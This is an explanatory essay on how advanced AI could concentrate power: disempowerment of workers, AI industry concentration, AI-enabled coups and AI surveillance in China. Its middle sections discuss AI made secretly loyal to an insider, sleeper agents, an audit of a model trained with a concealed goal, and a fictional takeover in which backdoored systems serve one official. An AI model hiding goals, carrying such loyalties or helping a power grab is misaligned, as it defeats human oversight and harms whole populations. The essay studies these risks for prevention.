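| Labour produces 60 of 100 | 80 | 70 | Rights |
| Labour produces 10 of 100 | 80 | 95 | Repression |
| Labour produces 60 of 100, but repression costs only a tenth of that | 80 | 94 | Repression |
| AI raises output to 1,000, labour still produces 60, rights still cost 20 | 980 | 970 | Rights |
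| As above, but rights cost a fifth of all output | 800 | 970 | Repression |

The plantation owner is in the third row, where people are essential but easy to force. The last two rows show that labour's share of output does not alone determine whether a ruler represses people. If AI makes a country ten times richer and workers produce as much as before, a ruler still loses 30 by repressing them. Whether that loss is enough to deter the ruler depends on whether people want a fixed standard of living or a fixed share of the new wealth.

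This model leaves out a great deal, including revolutions. In the second row, if repression carried a risk above about 16% that the ruler would lose everything, rights would again be the better choice. The model also leaves out the cost of police and the possibility that repression might drive away the researchers who keep the AI working.

The ruler in the example has no conscience, no rivals and no wish to be loved, though someone with 1,000 to spend might well give up 20 to be popular. The largest omission is that a democracy has no single owner who collects the country's output and decides which rights to grant. Voters grant rights to themselves, and the model leaves out how anyone would get into a position to stop them.

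### Losing influence without a tyrant

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, would not need a ruler who made this calculation. It starts with ordinary business decisions.

Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI does the work instead, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

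Competition pushes companies to replace people with AI, whether or not their managers like it. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose out to one that lets AI decide faster. Managers can copy an AI system in minutes, while training an accountant takes years. Employers also don't have to pay a minimum wage or social security contributions for AI systems. Young people who expect machines to take over a profession will avoid training for it, which leaves employers with fewer skilled humans to hire.

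People might live comfortably on dividends or state payments while directing less and less of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, which is much worse, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until even a rich economy no longer provides its people with necessities. This is harder to picture, because companies have human owners who want things. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee, and that some systems might in effect own themselves.

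Governments would be under similar pressure. Automated security forces would not refuse orders out of sympathy for the crowd. AI systems might replace the officials and judges who now use discretion to soften rigid laws, and people might be unable to understand the new systems' rules without another AI system to explain them. Crime and petty corruption might fall and public services improve, while voters gradually lost influence over the government. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture, where people's dependence on AI could weaken their judgement.

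Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, having the state tax AI and share out the money, would make people depend on the government for their income. The government would no longer need their work for tax revenue, so people would lose their economic leverage over the state as it gained leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this.

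All this assumes that AI keeps improving, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out about gradual disempowerment scenarios in general. How far automation goes also matters. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) distinguishes between economies where AI is only a tool people use, where it fully automates some essential tasks, and where it automates all of them. Workers keep a good deal of leverage, and may even become more valuable, as long as some essential task still needs them, so a general strike would be pointless only in the last of these economies.

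### The intelligence curse and the record of oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published in 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful organisations, such as governments and companies, invest in people for two reasons: people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. Once AI can do most work, the first reason would disappear. A parent might still want a human teacher, but the state would have little financial reason to pay for the school.

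They take the idea from the resource curse, the tendency of people in countries rich in oil or minerals to be poorer and less free than one would expect. Political scientists call a government that gets most of its income from such resources a rentier state. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

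Oil money does not always lead rulers to neglect their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had each kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand live births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that autocrats spend on welfare when they fear revolt, which supports the idea that leverage matters.

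Some writers on AI overlook this. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI by the number of tokens, or small chunks of text, it processes. It lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per resident. Drago and Laine report that Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and Congo about a third from mining, so the share of revenue cannot explain why the two countries are so different. Norway had a stable democracy, honest officials and an active press before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already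 fairly democratic did not.

Economists and political scientists still disagree about whether there is a general resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries over long periods, some back to 1800, and reported in 2011 that oil and minerals did not tend to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and started to collect most of the profits. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether states or companies receive the income from AI.

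Today's rich democracies resemble Norway more than Congo, which is encouraging, but Norway's government still needed Norwegian soldiers, officials and workers after the oil arrived. AI could replace all of them and, unlike oil, will not run out, so Drago and Laine expect it to have a stronger effect. No good democracy has yet stopped needing its people in practice, so we don't know what would happen to one that did.

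Drago and Laine think incentives win in the long run, though they don't think incentives settle everything. One of their examples, taken from a study by MacInnes and colleagues, resembles Orwell's argument about weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and power spread out again.

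If democracy protects people best when it comes first, the timing of reforms matters. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* points out that institutions that make rulers unaccountable also discourage them from reforming, so advising a dictator with oil wells to set up citizen oversight is of little use. *Position* draws a similar conclusion about AI, arguing that governments should pass an AI tax while they still have reason to care about the people the tax would help.

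### How concentrated the AI industry is

Much depends on how few organisations would control AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Stead and Hobbs give a figure nearly as high for just three of these companies, so the two estimates probably count different things.

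The companies that build the best models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading developers were using in December 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% range |
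|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world total and that all five developers together probably used less than half, so no developer was close to a monopoly. But OpenAI's computing power had grown about 17-fold in two years, and Epoch expects that the leading developers could take a much larger share within a few years.

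Sales of the best-known AI services are more concentrated. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent sales projected over a full year) at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November and had not grown in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

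Those figures exaggerate the gap between the two companies. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that when a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. OpenAI's annualized revenue in September would have been about $70 billion under Anthropic's method. Under either method, the two companies together earn only about a thousandth of the world's economic output, far too little to fund any government.

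Figures for whole companies also don't show how few people may be in charge. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, for example, while no shareholder has a majority at Microsoft.

### Why power might stay dispersed anyway

The leading AI companies compete hard, which is the simplest reason to expect no monopoly. Anthropic had far less revenue than OpenAI at the start of 2025 but had overtaken it by the summer of 2026, at least on the reported figures. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal treatment of AI agents, cites work by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib arguing that AI is not a natural monopoly, meaning an industry in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. If several firms sell similar systems, they have to cut prices, and much of the benefit goes to customers.

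Each new level of AI capability also becomes widely available quickly. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind the best closed ones at cybersecurity tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Cheap AI could give ordinary people abilities that only large organisations have had. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes how AI agents might draft policy proposals and run campaigns for small citizens' groups. It also warns that rich people could buy better agents and use them to get better results from courts and hospitals.

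Competition and low prices make it less likely that one company will rule everyone, but they do much less to protect workers. A hundred rival firms selling cheap AI would replace human labour at least as fast as a monopoly would, and Kulveit and colleagues think competition drives this replacement. Power could therefore be spread across many companies while most people have little of it.

Slow adoption would help workers more, because it would give them time to respond while they still had leverage. Hospitals, courts and armies take years to change how they work, and AI can't do most physical jobs until robots become good and cheap. Drago and Laine themselves expect robotics to slow the transition. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they predict several rival powers rather than a single winner, but they think people could still lose their economic importance.

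Voters could use that time. *How to Count AIs* points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Retired people show how much voting can achieve. Most of them do no paid work and few would be effective in a revolt, yet democratic governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care because they vote in large numbers. The comparison is imperfect because working people help protect retired people's right to vote. A government that tried to cancel elections today would have to overcome resistance from millions of workers, including its own soldiers and officials.

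The case for dispersal is therefore strongest over the next several years and in countries with working democracies. If voters secure a lasting share of the income from AI during that period, and keep people in the jobs where they could resist a seizure of power, they might never face the choice in the worked example. They would have to act before most of them had lost anything, which electorates do not often do.

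People outside the countries that lead in AI have fewer protections. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) argues that colonial empires, however brutal, depended on the people they exploited, and that advanced AI could replace exploitation with exclusion. Wealthy elites in poorer countries would probably keep their links to the new economy, while most of their fellow citizens would have nothing to offer it. A factory worker in Bangladesh might lose her job to an American company's AI, but she has no vote on how the United States taxes that company or spends the revenue.

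## How a small group could seize power with AI

A ruler who can do without people's labour still has to take control of a state, and anyone trying to do that illegally has always needed accomplices. Soldiers have to block the roads and officials carry out the new orders, and any of them might refuse or expose the plot. AI could let a plotter do without most of them.

### Why half of all coups fail

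The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a list of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. Singh thinks a coup is closer to what game theorists call a coordination game than to the usual picture of a battle won by the stronger force or a sort of election won by the side with more public support. In a coordination game, "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", according to a passage from his book quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*. An officer who hears that a general has seized the capital cannot tell whether the general will win. Backing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out, so the officer tries to guess what other officers will do.

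Suppose, using invented numbers, that a colonel is deciding whether to join a coup. He values promotion under the new regime at 1 and prison after a failed coup at −10. If he stays loyal, he loses nothing if the coup fails, but the new rulers will dismiss him if it succeeds, which he values at −4. If p is the chance of success, joining is worth p − 10(1 − p) to him and staying loyal is worth −4p, so he should join once p is above two-thirds. But p depends on how many other colonels think it is above two-thirds. Officers with the same grievances could therefore all join or all stay in barracks, depending on what each expects the others to do.

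Plotters therefore have to make victory look inevitable, which is why so many coups begin with the seizure of a radio station. Governments can also use the radio to stop a coup. When four retired French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, President de Gaulle went on the air and forbade soldiers to obey them. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, many units refused to cooperate, and the revolt collapsed within days.

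Coups used to be common. The law and national security website Lawfare reports from Singh's data that 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000, as did 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia. Coups are almost unknown in mature democracies. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had collapsed in the previous few decades, by a coup or otherwise.

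Singh's account suggests one reason. In a country where nobody can remember a coup, every colonel expects the others to stay loyal, so p starts near zero and nobody wants to go first. Ambitious people also have legal ways to gain power. And plotters who capture the capital still have to run the country afterwards. Wolfgang Kapp's troops took Berlin in March 1920 almost without a fight, but he gave up after four days because many officials ignored his orders and a general strike shut the city down.

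### What AI would change

Davidson and colleagues focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to attempt a takeover, and that even established democracies would be at risk. They identify three risk factors.

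The simplest route is AI that is loyal only to an institution's leader. A colonel deciding whether to join a coup has to guess what other officers will do, but drones and robots built to obey one commander would follow his orders regardless. The plotter would not need to automate the whole army. If a third of the forces were certain to obey him, human colonels would think him more likely to succeed, and some who would otherwise have stayed loyal to the government would join him. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. They expect armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons but fear that competition with rival countries will speed up adoption.

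A head of government could also start by replacing civil servants with loyal AI systems. These systems could watch and harass opponents, and after a coup they could replace striking workers, which Kapp could not do. Some governments already say they want to replace officials with AI. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. Governments often miss their targets for new technology, so neither change is certain.

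Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against because the institution using the AI doesn't know that it serves someone else. Anyone planting human spies has to recruit them one at a time, but an entire AI workforce may descend from a few systems, and later generations could inherit the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues think that leaders inside AI projects pose the greatest danger, especially once AI has replaced the employees who might have noticed the scheme. In small demonstrations, researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide a goal until they can act on it. This work shows that hidden loyalties are possible in principle, but not that anyone could get such a system through the checks an army would make before trusting it with weapons.

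The last risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few executives or officials might be the only people able to use millions of AI workers better than any human strategist or programmer, while everyone trying to restrain them had to rely on weaker AI or on people. No company has such an advantage now. Cotra points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, but she expects this balance to become much more precarious if there is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving the next ones. If research sped up tenfold, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A government could create the same gap by merging its country's AI projects into one.

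Each risk factor makes the others worse. Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a short story in which the American government puts a single official, Dr Nathan Reeves, in charge of all advanced AI development. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then uses it to make later systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces adopt those systems because nobody outside the project can detect the secret loyalty. When Reeves disagrees with the president about a war, he doesn't need the support of any officers. Combat robots surround the White House, and the generals cannot stop them.

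Some people interested in military matters find stories like this far-fetched. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing power by force is much harder than AI safety researchers suggest. Steckler is writing about AI systems acting for themselves, which would have to gain control of weapons that nobody meant to give them. The head of an AI company would face much the same difficulty, but a president already commands the army and would instead have to get it to accept illegal orders.

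### How likely is it?

On 26 November 2026, an author writing as nonplus published *Paths to extreme power concentration* in Forethought's newsletter and on the forum LessWrong. *Paths to extreme power concentration* estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Heads of government account for most of that risk. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and step in.

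These figures should not carry much weight. They are one person's gut estimates, combined with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and nonplus says the ranges around them are wide. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses can expose an inconsistency, but it adds no evidence. Small changes in the smaller guesses can also change the result a lot, and nobody can reliably tell a 40% chance from a 60% chance for something that has never happened. If a plot has to succeed at four separate steps, and each has a 50% chance, the plot has about a 6% chance. At 60% a step, the plot's chance is 13%, and at 40% it is under 3%.

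The 23% estimate applies only if superintelligence arrives this century with alignment solved. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of that should halve the estimate to get the risk from that kind of future.

In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, Alex Kastner reports that his team's guesses for the chance of a company head using AI to become dictator ranged from 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself doesn't take over.

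| | nonplus | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes control | Any group of fewer than 25 people | The head of an AI company, alone |
| What the estimate assumes | Superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved | No AI takeover |
| Estimate | About 23%, including about 8% for routes led by a company head | 2% to 20%, depending on the team member |

The 8% falls inside the older range, but this is weak support for either figure. The range is wide enough to include almost any estimate from someone who takes the danger seriously but doesn't think it likely, and Kastner says the chance would be higher if it included groups of plotters.

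Both estimates are about control of all or most of the world, which is much more than a coup in one country. According to 80,000 Hours, no country accounts for more than a quarter of world GDP. Davidson thinks that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to first seize the country that leads in AI, then expand from there. A coup that stopped at that country would not count towards the 23%, though it would still harm the people there.

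The ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages because nonplus gives a reason for it that people can check. Governments can stop AI companies when they choose to. In June 2026, as Gunitsky recounts, the American Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut off both models for every customer until the government lifted the order on 30 June. But a government has to notice a threat before it can stop it, so anyone who thinks officials would miss a hidden loyalty should raise the 8% estimate.

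### AI that refuses to help

If soldiers who refuse orders have been the main obstacle to coups, AI that can also refuse is an obvious safeguard. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build AI agents to obey the law even when they are instructed to break it. They think this matters most for AI that works for governments, since officials and soldiers are already supposed to refuse plainly illegal orders.

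Law-following AI would help most against an openly illegal coup. When President Alberto Fujimori of Peru illegally used the army to shut down Congress in April 1992, such AI would have refused to plan the operation. It would help much less against a leader who changes the law before acting. The Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, passed with more than the two-thirds majority that the German constitution required. By then the police had arrested many of the Communist deputies and driven others into hiding, and stormtroopers were in the hall to intimidate the deputies who remained. An AI system that only counted votes would have accepted the new law, while one that considered how the votes were obtained would have had to decide for itself that the government was illegitimate. Many people who fear dictators would be just as afraid of a machine with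 that authority.

A disputed election would make it unclear whom military AI should obey. Two people may each claim to be the lawful commander-in-chief, and the courts may take weeks to decide between them. If the AI obeyed neither until the courts ruled, plotters couldn't use it to seize power, but it would also be of little use if the country came under attack.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses in training to describe how its Claude models should behave, applies a standard of legitimacy as well as law. It says that people who seize power illegitimately have traditionally needed "many hands", and that Claude should think of itself as one of those hands and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It suggests judging legitimacy by whether the person is gaining power through a fair process, can still be held to account, and is acting openly.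 The Enabling Act would have failed at least the first two tests.

An army contains thousands of people with different consciences, so a plotter can never be sure that all of them will obey. A million copies of one AI model, however, have all been through the same training. If that training works, all of them will refuse to help a plotter, but if it fails, or someone with access to the model trains the refusal out of it, none may refuse. Using models from several developers would restore some of the variety found in an army.

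An AI system may also have too little information to tell that it should refuse a request. A soldier at a barricade can see the crowd, but a model asked to schedule lorries or summarise judges' voting records may have no information about what the work is for. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest governments.

A rule in a company's public model gives little protection if the company's leaders keep another model without the rule. Developers sometimes train "helpful-only" versions, which refuse nothing, for testing and research. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring every sufficiently powerful system to follow the published rules, including systems a company uses only internally. One commenter in the online discussion of Davidson and colleagues' report asked why companies should train helpful-only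 models at all. Someone agreed in reply that companies could probably manage without them, by making special versions only for particular tests and deleting them afterwards.

People also disagree about a more basic question, which is how firmly AI should hold to its refusals. If developers can retrain a model at will, a plotter among them can too, but if nobody can retrain it, nobody can fix its mistakes. Other commenters objected to giving AI fixed values for that reason. Anthropic's constitution generally gives priority to human oversight, so under it the model should refuse to take part in a power grab but should not resist its own correction. Much of the protection against a power grab then has to come from controls on who may change the model.

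Some routes to power would not involve asking AI to do anything it would refuse. In one that Rose Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, elections continue, voters who are growing richer choose whichever candidate offers them the most, and a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Each step might be legal, and some might even be popular.

### Inspecting AI and sharing it

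Audits are meant to catch what refusals cannot, including loyalties that somebody has hidden in a system. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) gives some idea of how well audits work. In this experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed to find it.

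This is good news for auditors who have full access, and it suggests governments should insist on that access. But the model was far weaker than the systems that worry Davidson and colleagues, and the teams knew they were looking for something. Davidson and colleagues warn that hidden loyalties could be very hard to detect if the AI project is technically far ahead of its overseers. The auditors would then have to rely on weaker AI to inspect stronger AI, or on the project's own systems, which might have the same hidden loyalties.

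Kastner is more hopeful. He thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. Much of this would be ordinary security, such as keeping records that executives cannot alter, monitoring every employee regardless of rank, and ensuring no single person or AI understands the whole monitoring system. Banks and nuclear weapons programmes have long used similar rules to stop anyone acting alone. These controls could work well against a company head but would be much less effective against a president who appoints the inspectors.

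Sharing access to AI among the branches of government would reduce the planning advantage a leader would gain from exclusive access. If the legislature and the courts had AI as capable as the executive's, they could check the executive's legal arguments, look for suspicious patterns in its spending and examine the systems it planned to give the army.

Equal access to an AI model does not give the branches of government equal power. A court that can run a thousand copies will struggle to keep up with a ministry that runs a million. If all three branches use the same model, a hidden loyalty in it may compromise all of them, so they would need different suppliers. The executive usually signs the contracts and decides what is secret, so it can delay or restrict the other branches' access. A legislature controlled by the leader's own party may not want to investigate. Wider access also makes the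 model easier to steal. One commenter on Davidson and colleagues' report was as frightened of hackers as of leaders, since a hacker who altered a model or impersonated a trusted official might also seize power.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power. But they argue that no leader could single-handedly remove some safeguards, such as government oversight, and that the rest will be harder to remove if people have set them up efficiently and made a convincing case for them. They also think some leaders will consider a coup only if an easy opportunity appears. That seems right for leaders of established democracies, most of whom have presumably never planned a coup.

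### Could a plotter trust the AI?

A plotter who replaces human accomplices with AI has to be sure the AI is loyal. Kastner's scenario assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want while nobody can confidently check what goals it has, and he admits that these two assumptions are in tension. If outsiders can't tell whether the AI is loyal to the company's head, he can't easily tell either. A plot in which the AI serves him would look essentially the same, until the end, as one in which it uses him and later discards him. He would also find it hard to ask people for help controlling the AI, because most people would oppose what he was doing.

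Kastner hopes this will deter plotters, and it may deter cautious ones. It probably won't deter everybody, since people kept attempting coups even though around half of those in Singh's data failed, often with prison or death as the penalty. Someone who has spent years getting good advice from an AI system may also trust it far more than a colonel trusts other colonels.

Gunitsky, who developed his argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier, thinks the plotter would still have to trust people. AI systems need engineers to maintain and retrain them, and the work is too technical for a ruler to judge. Those engineers could decide which warnings reach him, or delay an alert by a few hours during a revolt. Gunitsky and Schneier call them digital praetorians, after the imperial guard that protected Roman emperors and sometimes betrayed them. The Russian government seems to recognise that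 it depends on its programmers. After many of them fled in 2022, it offered programmers subsidised mortgages and exemptions from conscription. Many other autocracies would have to rent their AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, are to operate the Emirates' giant new data centre, so an Emirati ruler would depend partly on American companies and American law.

This objection is strong against plots that rely on AI like today's, but it weakens as AI takes over the engineers' work. Gunitsky mentions a prominent researcher who expects fully autonomous systems soon. With such systems, the plotter would no longer need engineers, but he would have nobody to tell him whether the AI was still loyal. Even while he needs them, the engineers give everyone else only limited protection, because they might replace him with another ruler, as the Roman guard generally did with emperors.

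### Could warnings make a coup more likely?

Publicising the danger of AI-enabled coups might give ambitious people ideas and might also frighten honest people into behaving badly. A commenter on Davidson and colleagues' report imagined leaders responding to the warning by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, so that anyone who seizes power will be on their side. Leaders might also race harder against China for the same reason. Another commenter replied that only one small group can win such a contest and that alliances made to win it often break down, so almost everyone would do better to cooperate in preventing a coup.

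Something like the cynical version has already happened. OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of Google DeepMind's power, and it now competes with DeepMind for the lead. Kastner quotes an email from OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever to Elon Musk, included in court documents from Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship", Sutskever wrote, referring to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work. He said that he and others shared that concern, and that they should therefore not create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

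The email also shows that keeping quiet about the danger would offer very little protection. The people best placed to seize power with AI were discussing the possibility years before Forethought published anything about it, while most voters and legislators had never heard of it. Describing the danger in general terms mainly informs the people who would have to prevent it. Researchers still have good reason to leave out detailed instructions.

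Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful leaders should want strong protections against coups as long as they don't know who would win, because each is more likely to be a coup's victim than its beneficiary. Any leader who gains a clear advantage in AI will no longer have this reason to want protections, so the rules would have to be in place before anyone gains one.

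## How AI strengthens authoritarian control

Autocrats who already hold power have to stop the population from removing them. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, shows how much labour that used to take. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informers, which together made one for every 60 of the country's some 16 million inhabitants. It kept about 111 kilometres of files, yet the government it protected collapsed that autumn.

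### The work of a police state

A police state has to collect information about people, make sense of it, guess who will cause trouble, censor them and punish them. The Stasi did nearly all of this by hand. Its officers steamed open letters, recorded phone calls and met informers in borrowed flats. Each new target took more of someone's time, so the Stasi could closely watch only a small part of the population.

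Phones and cameras have made it much cheaper to collect data on people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of Chinese police purchases, reports that local governments bought an average of over 2,000 surveillance cameras per prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) every quarter. In 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Minority languages have been harder to monitor, because companies have little commercial reason to build good models for them. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that the Chinese state is paying for models that can monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean.

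Surveillance was limited more by interpretation than by collection. If each of East Germany's 16 million people had produced 1,000 words of messages a day, reading everything would have taken about 133,000 officers, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. That is more than the Stasi's entire full-time staff. A small language model that costs ten cents per million tokens could read the same messages for about $2,000 a day. David Sacks considers Orwell's *1984* a better guide to the dangers of AI than *The Terminator*. In the novel, nobody knows whether the police are watching at any given moment, but AI could let the police watch everyone all the time.

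Governments are trying to use AI to understand people's messages, though a model may miss sarcasm or a private code. The *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, describes Anthropic's disclosure that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that misused its Claude models. The group also reports that Hong Kong plans to build an AI-powered "City Brain", and it fears that the authorities will use such systems to monitor politically sensitive people.

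There is less evidence that AI can predict dissent, and even a fairly accurate system would mostly flag innocent people, because so few people organise protests. In a city of ten million people, 1,000 of whom would organise a protest, a system that flagged 90% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else would list 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. A fair court could not convict anyone on that basis, but a police force willing to frighten innocent people could use AI to write warnings to everyone on the list.

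East Germany controlled its own newspapers but could not keep most of its people from watching West German television. Chinese censors have far more control over what people see. Ryan and colleagues report that AI systems now do much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. Because Chinese law makes companies censor their own services, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built AI censorship tools and sell them to smaller firms. However, over 100 job advertisements that Ryan and colleagues reviewed show that companies still hire people for their political and cultural judgement.

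Punishing people also used to require many officials. The Stasi sometimes preferred to ruin people's careers and friendships in secret, which required officers to plan each case individually. In June 2022, by contrast, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou stopped a protest by changing the Covid health codes of 1,317 bank customers to red in a database, which barred them from moving around freely. This required neither AI nor soldiers, though it caused an outcry and the authorities punished five officials. Chinese courts are now under pressure to use AI to recommend judgements and sentences, according to Ryan and colleagues, who think this could make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal.

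Governments may also be tempted to write more ambitious laws if AI makes them easier to enforce. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, discuss a Chinese law that came into effect in summer 2026. It forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity, which extends state control into the home, as totalitarian governments have tried to do. Lopez and Ottinger argue that only AI could realistically supply enough labour to enforce such a broad law. This is a prediction, and a law can frighten people even if it isn't enforced.

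### What facial recognition did to protest

Lists of government purchases don't show whether the technology works. Beraja and three other economists made the best-known attempt to measure its effects. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and matched them by place and date with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. Police and other security agencies had signed about 28,000 of these contracts with firms that make facial-recognition AI.

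Unrest led the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and much more after it. But something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues also looked at how unrest varied with the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm may affect whether anyone protests nearby, but it should not otherwise affect what the police buy. This method gave a larger estimate, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

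The police also bought more cameras after unrest. In the year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of the new ones desk jobs.

It was harder to measure whether the AI reduced later protest. The places with the most unrest bought the most AI, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause protest. Beraja and colleagues instead studied weather that usually brings unrest, and found that it had less effect where the police already had more AI. An extra standard deviation of police AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras combined cut it by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This suggests that police use of AI mattered, and that the result doesn't simply reflect richer or better-run places having both more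 AI and less protest.

The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The basic estimate for AI alone falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it meets the threshold in versions that account for differences in population. Weather alone was a weak predictor of unrest and became useful only when combined with unrest elsewhere in the country. The data also depend on news reports, so police who scared journalists away would appear to have reduced protest. Beraja and colleagues reply that China's censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

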